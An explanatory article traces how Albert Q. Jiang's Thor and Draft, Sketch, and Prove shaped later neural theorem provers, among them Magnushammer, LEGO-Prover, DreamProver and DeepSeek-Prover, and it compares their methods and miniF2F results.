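# How Albert Q. Jiang's Thor and Draft, Sketch, and Prove influenced later theorem provers

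## Thor and Draft, Sketch, and Prove: what Jiang and his co-authors built

Neural theorem proving uses language models to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The proofs are written as code in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle or Lean whose small trusted core verifies every step. In 2022 Albert Q. Jiang, then a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, published two ways of combining language models with older, symbolic automated provers, each with a different group of co-authors. Thor lets a language model pass a proof step to a symbolic prover. Draft, Sketch, and Prove (DSP) starts from an informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical language. A language model turns it into a formal outline, and a symbolic prover fills the gaps.

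### Why a language model needs a hammer

The user of a proof assistant states a theorem and then issues tactics, commands that each carry out or complete a step of the proof. Many tactics work only if the user names the right known facts. Premise selection is the task of finding those facts in a large library. The Archive of Formal Proofs, for example, is a public collection of Isabelle proofs that had more than 200,000 theorems by 2022.

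A hammer does this job automatically. *Hammering towards QED* (Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2016) describes three parts that run in sequence. A premise selector picks the library facts that look relevant to the current goal. A translation module rewrites the goal and those facts in the simpler logic of external automated provers. If one of these provers finds a proof, a reconstruction module rebuilds it inside the proof assistant, so nobody has to trust the external program. Isabelle's hammer is Sledgehammer.

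Language models were poor at premise selection, which means choosing the library facts to use in a proof. The usual neural prover of the time was a step prover, a model that proposes the next tactic from the current proof state, inside a search that keeps the most promising partial proofs. In *Thor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that the proposed steps moved a proof forward 28.2% of the time when they named no premises, but only 1.9% of the time when they did. A model must either remember the library from training or see the candidate facts in its input, and 300 candidates with their definitions could run well past 10,000 characters, too long for standard models of the day.

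### Thor

Thor uses the hammer for premise selection and the model for everything else. Most of the method consists of preparing the training data, a large set of Isabelle proofs split into pairs of a proof state and the step that followed it.

1. Run the hammer on each proof state.
2. If the hammer succeeds, delete the original step and put a single special word, the hammer token, in its place. If it fails, keep the original step.
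3. Train the language model on the edited pairs.
4. When proving a new theorem, let the model propose steps as usual, and call Sledgehammer whenever it outputs the token.

The paper's example comes from a proof that √2 is irrational. One step claims that a number *a* is even and cites two library facts to justify it, one about the parity of powers and one about odd numbers. Thor's training data has only the hammer token in place of the facts' names, so the model learns when a hammer is likely to work but doesn't practice choosing facts.

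Jiang and colleagues tested this with a fairly small model (700 million parameters) on 3,000 held-out theorems from PISA, a dataset of Isabelle proofs. The model alone proved 39.0% of them and Sledgehammer alone proved 25.7%. Run separately, the two proved 48.8% between them, while Thor proved 57.0%. So at least 8.2% of the theorems were proved only when the model and Sledgehammer worked within a single proof. For one of these, a lemma about the columns of a matrix, the model unfolded a definition and ran a general simplifying tactic, and Sledgehammer then closed the remaining goals. Thor's advantage also grew with the number of premises a proof needed, as one would expect if premise selection had been the obstacle.

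Having a hammer to call clearly helps a great deal, but the evidence for using the token to teach the model when to call it is much weaker. In a variant, the team trained the model on the unedited data, so that it learned to select premises as well as when to call the hammer. They then called Sledgehammer whenever the model wrote *metis*, *meson* or *smt*, three commands that in Isabelle proofs indicate that Sledgehammer found the step. This version scored 55.4%, against 57.0% for the one that learned only when to call the hammer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the extra task is a distraction. They may be right, but the gap is only 1.6 points, or about 48 theorems in 3,000, hardly more than the 1.3 points the system lost when they made the model's proposals less varied.

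PISA consists of ordinary library material. MiniF2F became the standard test for competition mathematics. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, formally stated 488 problems, 244 for validation and 244 for testing, so that researchers could compare provers across proof assistants. The problems range from school exercises to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They lean towards algebra, number theory and inequalities, because geometry and combinatorics were hard to state formally. When the original problem is to find an answer, the formal version usually includes that answer and leaves only the proof. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found mismatches between the formal and informal statements of more than half the problems.

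On the test half, Thor raised the language model's score from 24.2% to 29.9%. The model and Sledgehammer, run separately, solved 27.5% between them, so combining them in Thor solved only about six more problems. Thor also scored slightly higher than a Lean system from OpenAI, which had reached 29.6%, a difference of less than one problem. That system used expert iteration, training a prover repeatedly on the checked proofs it had found. Jiang and colleagues estimated that doing the same in Isabelle would take 100 hours of human formalizing and 500 hours on Google's AI chips, whereas Thor required little beyond ordinary training.

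The two techniques are compatible. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, also from 2022, Wu, Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's code-writing model Codex to translate competition problems into Isabelle statements, a process known as autoformalization. Two rounds of expert iteration on 3,363 of these translations raised a Thor-style prover's success rate from 29.9% to 35.2%. The team inspected 150 translations by hand and found only 38 perfect, so the translations evidently did not have to be faithful to be useful for training.

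### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

Thor still builds a proof one step at a time, and it learns only from formal proofs, which are scarce. The largest formal corpus, Isabelle's, was less than 0.6 gigabytes. Informal mathematics is plentiful, and Jiang, Welleck and colleagues set out to use it in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022).

Draft, Sketch, and Prove has three stages. First, a person or a language model writes an informal proof, called the draft. A language model then turns the draft into a proof sketch, a formal outline that states the proof's intermediate claims but leaves a gap where each claim's own proof should go. Finally, an automated prover tries to fill the gaps, and the attempt fails if any remain. Isabelle checks the completed proof against the formal statement of the problem.

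The paper's example is to show that 10*a* ≤ 28*a*² + 1 for every real number *a*. The informal proof completes the square. It is enough to show that 0 ≤ 28*a*² − 10*a* + 1. The square (*a* − 5/28)² is never negative, and it equals *a*² − (10/28)*a* + (5/28)². Multiplying by 28 gives 0 ≤ 28*a*² − 10*a* + 25/28, and since 25/28 is less than 1, the result follows.

The sketch announces the reduced inequality first, under the label c0, and nests five smaller claims inside its proof. Read in the order in which they support one another, the gaps are these:

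| Label | Claim in the sketch | What closes the gap mathematically |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | (*a* − 5/28)² = *a*² − (10/28)*a* + (5/28)² | expanding the square |
| c2 | 0 ≤ *a*² − (10/28)*a* + (5/28)² | c1, plus the fact that squares are never negative |
| c3 | 0 ≤ 28*a*² − 10*a* + 28(5/28)² | multiplying c2 by 28 |
| c4 | 0 ≤ 28*a*² − 10*a* + 28(5/28 · 5/28) | writing the square as a product |
| c5 | 0 ≤ 28*a*² − 10*a* + 25/28 | arithmetic |
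| c0 | 0 ≤ 28*a*² − 10*a* + 1 | c5, and 25/28 < 1 |
| goal | 10*a* ≤ 28*a*² + 1 | moving terms across c0 |

This sketch follows the informal proof almost sentence by sentence, but adds c4, a step nobody would bother to write for a human reader. Each gap is now small, but the sketch is not yet a proof. For c2 it cites only c1, so the gap-filling prover has to supply the fact about squares.

That prover was entirely symbolic. It ran 11 stock tactics on each gap, with ten seconds for each, and fell back on Sledgehammer if none worked. A finished proof of the first problem from the first IMO, in 1959, shows how the language model and the prover divided the work. The problem is to show that the fraction (21*n* + 4)/(14*n* + 3) never simplifies. Simple tactics closed four of the five gaps. The fifth, the central claim about the greatest common divisor, took a line citing ten facts that the language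 model had not supplied.

Codex wrote the sketches without being trained for the task. Each prompt contained three worked examples, drawn from 20 that the team had prepared by hand, followed by the new problem and its informal proof. In the examples, a comment before each block of Isabelle code repeated the matching part of the informal proof. The team made 100 attempts at each problem, generating either 100 sketches from one human proof or one sketch from each of 100 model-written drafts. The model-written drafts came from Codex and three sizes of Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text.

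These are the results on the miniF2F test set, with changes relative to DSP with human drafts:

| System | Problems proved | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Automated prover alone (11 tactics, then Sledgehammer) | 20.9% | |
| DSP with human drafts | 39.3% | |
| DSP with drafts by the largest Minerva | 38.9% | |
| Human drafts, without in-line comments | 36.5% | −2.8 |
| Without informal proofs | 34.0% | −5.3 |
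| Human drafts, without the automated prover | 30.3% | −9.0 |

With 100 sketches per problem, the results from human and Minerva drafts differed by one problem. When the team doubled the budget to 200, they proved 209 problems across both halves of the benchmark with Minerva's drafts and 203 with the human ones, apparently because Minerva's drafts were more varied. On the IMO problem above, the human proof failed and a Minerva proof worked. The human author had written the greatest common divisor of two numbers as a pair in brackets, and Codex copied the notation into Isabelle, where it means an ordered pair. The resulting claim was false and therefore unprovable. Minerva had instead written out the steps of the Euclidean algorithm as plain equations.

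Removing the automated prover lowered the success rate most. For that test, the team replaced the sketches in the prompt with complete proofs so that Codex would write complete proofs too, a practice now known as whole-proof generation. With human drafts and the prover, DSP needed only seven attempts per problem to match what this version achieved in 100. Removing the informal proofs lowered the success rate by 5.3 points, which includes the effect of losing the comments copied from the informal text. Even without a draft, sketching raised the automated prover's success rate from 20.9% to 34.0%. So most of DSP's gain came from splitting the problem into pieces that a symbolic prover could handle, and the informal proof added a smaller amount.

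The difference between Thor's 29.9% and DSP's 39.3% can't be credited to the method alone, because DSP also used much larger models. Thor's model had 700 million parameters, while DSP used models with up to hundreds of billions. When Codex wrote both the drafts and the sketches, DSP scored 35.3%, about the same as the 35.2% scored by the small prover that Wu and colleagues had trained on autoformalized problems.

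### Wrong drafts, valid proofs

Jiang and colleagues also took 50 Minerva drafts that had led to valid formal proofs and checked them by hand. Only 29 were entirely correct. Sixteen contained a definite error, and five were nonsense that just restated the conclusion.

A bad draft can still lead to a valid proof because Isabelle checks only the finished formal proof against the formal statement. In 13 of the 21 cases, the informal proof hardly mattered because the automated prover could solve the problem alone. One nonsense draft, for instance, just asserted what it was meant to prove, that 1529 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 6. In the other eight cases, Codex repaired the argument while writing the sketch, either by skipping the faulty step or by stating a correct version. For example, one draft started an induction from *n* = 1, but the sketch started from 0, as Isabelle's definition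 of the natural numbers requires.

A valid formal proof is therefore weak evidence that the informal proof behind it was sound. The evidence is stronger for problems that the automated prover cannot solve alone. Of the 27 drafts for those problems, 21 were fully correct and none was nonsense.

### The competing result in Lean

DSP set a record for miniF2F in Isabelle, but not for miniF2F as a whole. A few months earlier, *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) had reported solving 41.0% of the test problems in Lean. Its step prover used a search in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero and kept training on its own proof searches, including searches on the validation problems. The 41.0% is a pass@64 result, meaning that the prover had 64 attempts at each problem and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

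The 41.0% and the 39.3% are not directly comparable, because the two proof assistants offer different tactics and automation. Such differences can greatly affect results. In the original miniF2F experiments, Zheng and colleagues applied the same neural method in Lean, which has powerful tactics, and in Metamath, which has none. With one attempt per problem, it proved 24.6% of the test problems in Lean and 1.3% in Metamath.

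Jiang and his co-authors chose Isabelle because it had one of the largest collections of proofs for a model to learn from, and because they considered Sledgehammer the best tool of its kind. Isabelle also supports a declarative style, in which the user states intermediate claims in order and proves each one separately. An outline with the proofs missing fits naturally into that style.

### Who contributed what

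The formal proof sketch is almost twenty years older than DSP. Freek Wiedijk, of the University of Nijmegen, introduced it in his 2003 paper *Formal proof sketches*, and Jiang and his co-authors cite him for it. Wiedijk's *The formal proof sketch challenge* describes a text that reads much like an informal proof and is also a skeleton of the full formal one. He worked by hand in Mizar, an older proof assistant, and in that paper he wrote the sketch first and then completed it. His later collection, *Ten Formal Proof Sketches*, presents each informal proof followed by its sketch and full formal proof. In the entry on √2, the sketch goes from "*a*² is even" to "*a* is even" without giving a reason, and the full proof adds the reference to the library.

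Isabelle users, too, were already used to writing a list of claims and calling Sledgehammer on each. DSP added an informal proof and a language model that uses it to write the outline.

Jiang, Sean Welleck and Jin Peng Zhou were joint first authors on DSP, and Yuhuai Wu and Guillaume Lample, who had also led the HyperTree work, were joint senior authors. According to the paper's list of contributions, Jiang conceived the idea of using proof sketches and ran the experiments. Welleck built the first version of the pipeline and the first prompts, Zhou produced the Minerva drafts, and Lample proposed the in-line comments. Jiang was the first of eight authors on Thor and the second author, after Wu, on the autoformalization paper.

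Jiang explains how these projects relate in his 2024 Cambridge thesis, *Language models for verifiable mathematical automation*. It groups Thor and DSP with the autoformalization work and with Magnushammer, a later replacement for Sledgehammer that uses a neural network to select premises.

Between them, Thor and DSP made six design choices that later provers could keep or replace:

1. Handing routine steps to a symbolic prover, which both systems do.
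2. Teaching the model when to call that prover, as Thor does with its token.
3. Writing an informal proof before any formal one.
4. Turning the informal proof into a sketch with gaps.
5. Prompting a general model with a few examples instead of training it, as DSP does with Codex.
6. Working in Isabelle, with its declarative style and Sledgehammer.

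## LEGO-Prover and the other Isabelle provers that extended the two methods

After 2022, researchers working in Isabelle, including Jiang and some of his co-authors, tried to improve Thor and DSP one component at a time. They began with Sledgehammer, which both systems use.

### Magnushammer

Sledgehammer picks facts using hand-written rules and older forms of machine learning, and it soon stops benefiting from extra computing power. *Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, including Jiang, 2023) replaced Sledgehammer with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models.

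Magnushammer ranks facts in two stages. The first turns the proof state and every available fact into vectors (lists of numbers), scores each fact by how closely its vector's direction matches that of the proof state's vector, and keeps the best 1,024. A typical proof state has 30,000 to 50,000 facts available, but this stage is fast because the system stores their vectors in advance. In the second stage, the network processes the proof state together with one fact at a time and estimates the probability that the fact is relevant. This is much slower, but more accurate because the network processes both texts at once.

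Magnushammer also doesn't use Sledgehammer's external provers. It gives Isabelle's own tactics the top-ranked fact, then the top two, the top four and so on up to 1,024, with two seconds for each try. Short lists are worth trying because extra facts widen the tactics' search.

The training data consisted of 4.4 million pairs, each matching a proof state with a fact used there. Human proofs supplied 1.1 million of them. The other 3.3 million came from proofs generated by Sledgehammer, which the new tool replaced, and took about 17 years of processor time. But training on only about 4,000 pairs was enough to beat Sledgehammer.

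Magnushammer alone proved 59.5% of 1,000 PISA theorems, while Sledgehammer proved 38.3%. Using Magnushammer in Thor raised the success rate from 57.0% to 71.0%, with a language model of 86 million parameters instead of 700 million. Some of that gain may come from different test conditions. The 57.0% comes from the original Thor paper, which reported only 25.7% for Sledgehammer on PISA, so the two teams evidently ran Sledgehammer under different settings.

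On the miniF2F test set, the original Thor scored 29.9%, Magnushammer alone 34.0%, and Thor with Magnushammer 37.3%. Magnushammer alone thus did better than the original Thor on both benchmarks, with no language model proposing steps. This fits Thor's premise that choosing facts was the main obstacle, and suggests that Sledgehammer had only partly removed it.

Mikuła and colleagues expected that DSP would also improve if Magnushammer filled its gaps, but they did not test this. Researchers who extended DSP mostly kept Sledgehammer and worked on the text written before it runs.

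### Better informal proofs for DSP

*Decomposing the Enigma* (Zhao, Li and Kong, 2023) replaced the informal proof with a short list of subgoals, because a proof written for people is not necessarily a good guide for a model writing Isabelle code. In one example, *n* leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and the task is to prove that 2*n* + 1 is divisible by 7. The subgoals are to write *n* as 7*k* + 3, substitute this into 2*n* + 1 and simplify, and show that the result is divisible by 7. Wenda Li had also worked on Thor and DSP.

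The team wrote subgoals by hand for 61 example problems and then refined them over 15 rounds. In each round, ChatGPT tried to formalize each step, the proof assistant checked the result, and ChatGPT split any step that failed into smaller ones. The refined examples were more uniform in style and closer to what the prover could handle.

They also changed how the system chose its examples. A prompt had room for fewer than five on average, and success depended on which examples it contained and their order. The team tried random selections of examples on validation problems and kept the 137 that led to proofs. They used these to train a diffusion model, a generative model best known for producing images, to choose and order the examples for each new problem.

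The full system proved 45.5% of the miniF2F test problems, against 38.9% for DSP with Minerva's drafts. Without subgoals or the example chooser, it scored 38.5%, so little of the gain came from the move from Codex and Minerva to ChatGPT. Subgoals alone raised the score to 44.3%, and the example chooser alone to 40.6%. The chooser helped more when the system made fewer calls to the model. With it, the system reached 38.5% in only 20 calls per problem, but the chooser's advantage faded as the number of calls approached 100. A follow-up, *SubgoalXL* (2024), kept the subgoals but trained models to write them, along with the formal statements and proofs, instead of relying on prompts alone.

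In DSP, an attempt fails if even one gap is left unfilled, and the next attempt uses no information from the failure. *More Details, Please* (Tarrach, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the unfilled gaps to revise the informal proof. After the automated prover has tried every gap, a language model rewrites the informal steps behind the unfilled ones in more detail and leaves the other steps unchanged. The system then makes a new sketch from the expanded proof.

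With GPT-4o, this expansion raised the score on the miniF2F test set from 34.8% to 38.1% for the same number of attempts, a gain of eight problems. Tarrach and colleagues found no further benefit from repeating it. The result is evidence that added detail helps, though the improved score was still slightly below the 39.3% that DSP had reached with Codex.

### How LEGO-Prover works

All these systems treat each problem separately, so if a model proves a useful lemma (a smaller theorem needed along the way), the lemma is lost when the next problem begins. *LEGO-Prover* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2023) keeps such lemmas in a growing library once Isabelle has checked them. It uses the same human-written informal proofs, number of attempts per problem and gap-filling prover as DSP. ChatGPT decomposes the informal proofs, formalizes them and writes the lemmas. Haiming Wang and Huajian Xin, the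 first two authors, later built provers for Lean.

An attempt at a problem has four steps:

1. The decomposer rewrites the informal proof as steps closer to the structure of Isabelle code. It also proposes formal statements of lemmas that might help, called requests.
2. The system searches the library for lemmas similar to the requests and to the problem itself, and adds a handful of them to the prompt.
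3. The formalizer writes a complete Isabelle file, which may include new lemmas before the main theorem. Where one of its tactics fails, the gap-filling prover tries to repair the step.
4. Lemmas that Isabelle accepts go into the library. The statements of those that fail join the list of requests.

Meanwhile a second component, the evolver, adds to the library by trying to prove outstanding requests and by rewriting existing lemmas to make them more useful. For example, it may replace particular numbers with variables, extend a result to more dimensions or isolate the key idea. Isabelle checks each new lemma, and the system discards near-duplicates. The library grew to 22,532 lemmas. Just over half were rewritten versions of earlier ones, and only 10.8% came from attempts at the problems.

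With human drafts, LEGO-Prover proved 50.0% of the miniF2F test problems, a record for Isabelle at the time. With GPT-4 drafts it proved 45.5%, the same as Zhao and colleagues. LEGO-Prover therefore proved 11 more problems with human drafts than with model-written ones, whereas DSP had proved one more.

To measure what the library added, Wang and colleagues compared the full system with a version that lacked both the library and the evolver, giving each 50 attempts per validation problem. The full system proved 50.4% of the problems and the reduced one 47.1%, a difference of eight problems. Even at face value, this difference is probably the smaller part of LEGO-Prover's improvement on DSP. The baseline that Zhao and colleagues ran without their two changes, which is essentially DSP with ChatGPT, proved 41.8% of the same problems with up to 100 attempts each. LEGO-Prover without its library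 proved more with half as many attempts, perhaps because its decomposer also rewrites the informal proof into steps that suit Isabelle.

The comparison also kept the number of attempts equal, but not the amount of computing. The evolver ran eight processes for every three that worked on the problems, and the version without the library ran none of those eight.

### Were the lemmas ever reused?

Wang and colleagues reported that, of the 135 validation problems solved with human drafts, 24% had proofs that drew on a lemma from the library. About half of these proofs copied the lemma, and the rest imitated it. Their main example of copying is a lemma stating that *x* + 1/(2*x*) ≥ √2 for every positive *x*, but the problem itself reduces to this inequality. A lemma made for one problem can help solve it, but a library is worth keeping only if its lemmas also help with other problems.

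In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) looked for such cases in LEGO-Prover's published logs, which cover the final, successful attempts. Of more than 20,000 lemmas, 1,233 appeared in the prompts for those attempts, and one of these appeared word for word in two solutions. When they searched for lemma names instead, to allow for small edits, they found six that each occurred in two solutions and none that occurred in three.

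They suggested that LEGO-Prover benefits from retrying failed steps, since the evolver keeps working on lemmas that an earlier attempt could not prove. To test this, they gave each problem its own library, so that no lemma could pass from one problem to another. This version solved just one problem fewer than the original, but the test covered only 12 problems, too few for a firm conclusion.

A larger study by the same researchers, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), ran LEGO-Prover with three newer OpenAI models. It also checked for inexact reuse by measuring how much of a lemma's text would have to change for the lemma to appear in a solution. The lemmas in the prompt resembled the resulting solutions more than other library lemmas did, so the models were using them. But these lemmas were no more likely than the others to resemble two different solutions. Of the 189 successful proofs with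 GPT-4o-mini, 13 contained a lemma copied word for word, and no lemma was copied into more than one proof.

The study then compared LEGO-Prover with DSP at equal cost. One LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as a DSP attempt with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, and 14 times as much with o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. These are the scores, all with human drafts:

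| Model | Test problems used | DSP | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover leads when both systems get the same number of attempts, but the lead disappears or reverses when they get the same budget.

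The evidence on reuse is strong because the original logs and the new runs agree, but the evidence on cost is weaker. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues could not reproduce LEGO-Prover's original performance. They got 25.8%, far below the published 50.0%, although their DSP score was close to what they expected. The original versions of ChatGPT were no longer available, and rewording the prompts did not explain the difference. The researchers also tested the stronger models on only small samples of the problems, about 24 for o3-mini. The original LEGO-Prover may therefore have been worth its extra cost, though not because of shared lemmas.

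Later Isabelle provers reached higher scores by other means. *ProofAug* (2025) analyzes the structure of a model's proof in fine detail. It proved 52.5% of the miniF2F test set with at most 100 queries to the model, and 56.1% with 500. On a corrected version of the problems, it reached 66.0% with up to 2,100 queries. *HybridProver* (2025), which uses models trained on Isabelle proofs, raised the 56.1% result to 59.4%.

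### DreamProver's smaller library

Xujie Si, a co-author of both critiques, later helped build *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), whose lemmas do get reused. *DreamProver* works in Lean and learns a separate lemma library for each area of mathematics from 100 or fewer training problems.

Learning alternates between two stages. In the "wake" stage, a language model tries to prove the training problems with the current library. If it fails, it writes a proof sketch, as in DSP, and turns each gap into a theorem to prove separately. In the "sleep" stage, the system groups similar theorems from the wake stage, and the model proposes general lemmas that would help prove each group. The system keeps only lemmas it can prove, and drops the least used when the library is full. After five cycles, each library has fewer than 100 lemmas, so the whole library fits in a prompt, whereas LEGO-Prover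 had to search among thousands.

The test problems were new to the system, so any use of a lemma on them is a transfer from one problem to another. These are the results with GPT-5.3-Codex in three areas:

| Area | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Problems proved | Proved with a library lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 104 | 71 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 37 | 29 |
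| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 26 | 18 |

This largely answers the objection about reuse, most clearly for inequalities, where each useful lemma was used nearly three times on average. In the other two areas, most useful lemmas were used only once. Many of the lemmas are textbook results, such as Fermat's little theorem and Nesbitt's inequality, so part of the benefit may come from showing the model a short list of relevant facts, which is a form of premise selection.

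DreamProver's performance depends heavily on how it builds its library. On the inequalities, it proved 104 of 154 problems with its own library and 55 without one. It proved 61 when Zhang and colleagues substituted a library in the style of LEGO-Prover, built in one pass and searched for each problem.

DreamProver generated on average 48% less text per test problem than Hilbert, a Lean system that splits problems into smaller ones without keeping a library, but that figure leaves out training. When training is added using the paper's own numbers, DreamProver's total is about 5% below Hilbert's for inequalities and number theory and more than 40% above it for combinatorics. DreamProver still proved more problems in all three areas, and the training text would be a smaller share of the total over a larger set of problems. The fairest counterpart to the test that LEGO-Prover failed would be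 a comparison with plain prompting that generates the same amount of text. GPT-5.3-Codex alone, with 32 attempts per problem, proved 56 of the inequalities with about half as much text as DreamProver used.

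## DeepSeek-Prover: from complete proofs to training on sketches

DSP and most of its Isabelle successors prompted a general language model for a proof sketch and used Sledgehammer to fill the gaps. The first two versions of DeepSeek-Prover, released in 2024 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, instead write whole proofs in Lean without a hammer, after training on a very large set of machine-made proofs. The third version, V2, released in 2025, used proof sketches again, mainly to make training data.

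### Eight million proofs instead of a hammer

In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) considered DSP and its successors a significant improvement on earlier provers, but still not good enough for practical use. They blamed the shortage of text pairing informal mathematics with formal proofs, and set out to generate more.

For DeepSeek-Prover V1, the DeepSeek team collected 869,659 problems from the web, mostly high-school and undergraduate exercises and competition questions, and had a model with 7 billion parameters translate them into Lean statements. The model had been trained for this on MMA, a 2023 dataset by Albert Jiang, Wenda Li and Mateja Jamnik, in which GPT-4 had put statements from Lean's library into ordinary language. V1 therefore builds directly on Jiang's work, though on this dataset rather than on Thor or DSP.

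Many of the translations were poor, so the team had the model grade them and dropped those it rated "fair" or "poor". The model also tried to derive a contradiction from each statement's assumptions, since contradictory assumptions prove anything. The team dropped the statements where it succeeded, such as one that assumed the square of every complex number is −1. These filters left 712,073 statements, of which at least a fifth were still false. The team therefore had the model try to prove each statement and its negation at the same time, stopping when either attempt succeeded. The team trained the model on the proofs that Lean accepted, then repeated the cycle with the improved model. The final dataset held 8 million statements with proofs.

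Training on generated proofs helped much more than training on Lean's own library. With 128 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 27.5% of the miniF2F test set, a version trained on the library solved 31.2%, and a version trained on generated proofs solved 42.6%. The generated data was about 13 times larger, so the difference reflects the amount of data as much as the kind. After all the rounds of training, V1 solved 46.3% with 64 attempts per problem and 50.0% with 65,536, a gain of nine problems from about a thousand times as many attempts.

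V1 still relies on symbolic automation through some of Lean's more powerful tactics. Its proof of a question about the average score of two school classes consists almost entirely of standard tactics that clear fractions, simplify expressions and solve linear equations. DSP's 11 tactics did similar work. But V1 has to supply the facts that such tactics need, a task Thor was built to spare its model. For example, when V1 proves that 1 + *nx* ≤ (1 + *x*)ⁿ, it gives an inequality tactic the fact that a certain square is never negative.

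### V1.5: informal steps inside the proof

Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) noted in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* that in proofs of this kind the model often relied on brute force. It strung together high-level tactics whose inner workings it had no access to, where a person would reason step by step. They thought this would limit it on harder problems.

A larger DeepSeek model added comments to the existing training proofs, with a complete informal solution at the top and a sentence of explanation before individual tactics. A prover trained on these examples writes the informal solution first, then alternates between explanation and code.

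The layout closely resembles that of DSP's in-line comments. But when Xin and colleagues explain the method, they compare it with Lean-STaR, which reasons in words before each proof step. They cite DSP elsewhere, as an example of whole-proof generation, so they may well have arrived at the layout independently.

The comments made little difference to the score. With 128 attempts, V1.5 solved 51.6% of the test problems when prompted to reason in comments and 50.5% when not, a gap of about three problems. Removing the comments from DSP had lowered its score by 2.8 points.

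V1.5 also added reinforcement learning, in which the model received a reward each time Lean accepted a proof, and a way to recover from failed proofs. A model that writes the entire proof at once has to predict how each tactic will change the proof state, and one wrong prediction can invalidate the rest of the proof. V1.5 can cut a failed proof at the first error, add Lean's report of the current proof state as a comment, and continue from there. A tree search chooses where to resume and favors attempts that reach new proof states. This method is a partial return to the step provers that Thor had built on. V1.5's best scores were 60.2% in single-pass generation and 63.5% with the search.

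### V2: sketches become training data

By V2 the debt to DSP is explicit. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, present it as the model for using informal reasoning to break up a formal proof. (They describe its sketches as natural-language text, although DSP's sketches are formal.) Their own procedure has four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, reasons about the problem informally and writes a Lean sketch.
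2. Each gap in the sketch becomes a theorem of its own, with the earlier claims as premises.
3. A 7-billion-parameter prover tries to prove each of these theorems.
4. If it proves them all, the pieces join into a complete proof of the original problem.

Lean introduces an intermediate claim with the word `have` and marks a missing proof with `sorry`. As an illustration, DSP's example, 10*a* ≤ 28*a*² + 1, could have this sketch in Lean:

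```lean
theorem example_ineq (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h2 : (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2
      = a ^ 2 - (10 / 28) * a + (5 / 28) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h3 : 0 ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 25 / 28 := by sorry
  sorry
```

For the gap at `h3`, the small prover would receive the following theorem:

```lean
theorem gap_h3 (a : ℝ)
    (h1 : 0 ≤ (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2)
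    (h2 : (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2
      = a ^ 2 - (10 / 28) * a + (5 / 28) ^ 2) :
    0 ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 25 / 28 := by sorry
```

It can take `h1` and `h2` for granted, and only has to combine them and multiply by 28.

Up to this point, V2 is DSP in Lean, with a trained model as the gap-filling prover. Ren and colleagues then used the finished proofs in a new way. They selected problems that the small prover could not solve in one piece but whose gaps it had all filled. They attached DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to each complete proof, which gave them a few hundred examples of informal thinking followed by a formal proof. They trained a 671-billion-parameter model on these examples and a larger collection of plain proofs.

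The gaps were also useful as training problems, because a prover learns nothing from a problem it never solves, and a gap is usually easier than the theorem it came from. The team added each gap to the training set in two forms, one with the earlier claims as premises and one without.

The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning, again rewarding each proof that Lean accepted. The model's finished proofs often left out claims it had planned, so early in this stage the team also rewarded it for including all of them. They say this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but give no figures.

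The trained model doesn't need a separate prover to fill gaps. In its reasoning mode, it writes an informal plan, a sketch with gaps and then the complete proof in one piece of text, so a single model now performs all three of DSP's stages.

The paper's example of this mode, the first problem of the 1992 IMO, shows that the sketch can be the weakest part. The problem concerns integers 1 < *p* < *q* < *r* for which (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1)(*r* − 1) divides *pqr* − 1. The informal plan defines *k* as the quotient, shows that it is at most 3, and works through the three values. The sketch contains only four claims: *p* ≥ 2, *q* ≥ 3, *r* ≥ 4, and the final answer. Nearly all the difficulty is therefore left to the proof of the last claim. The complete proof returns to the plan's structure, bounding *k* and splitting into cases. The plan also contains an algebra error, giving a product as −47 instead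 of 20, but both values are impossible there, so the conclusion stands. DSP's drafts had likewise remained usable despite errors.

### What did the sketches contribute?

V2 solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts each and 88.9% with 8,192. It also solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, with up to 1,024 attempts each. These were large advances, but Ren and colleagues did not train a version without the sketches, so their results don't show how much decomposition contributed. Three other sources give partial evidence of its effect.

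The DeepSeek-Prover team used the validation half of miniF2F for training. During training, DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 220 of its 244 problems. The finished 671-billion-parameter model then made 8,192 attempts at each of the remaining 24 and solved two. It is unknown how many problems the small prover would have solved alone with the same computing power.

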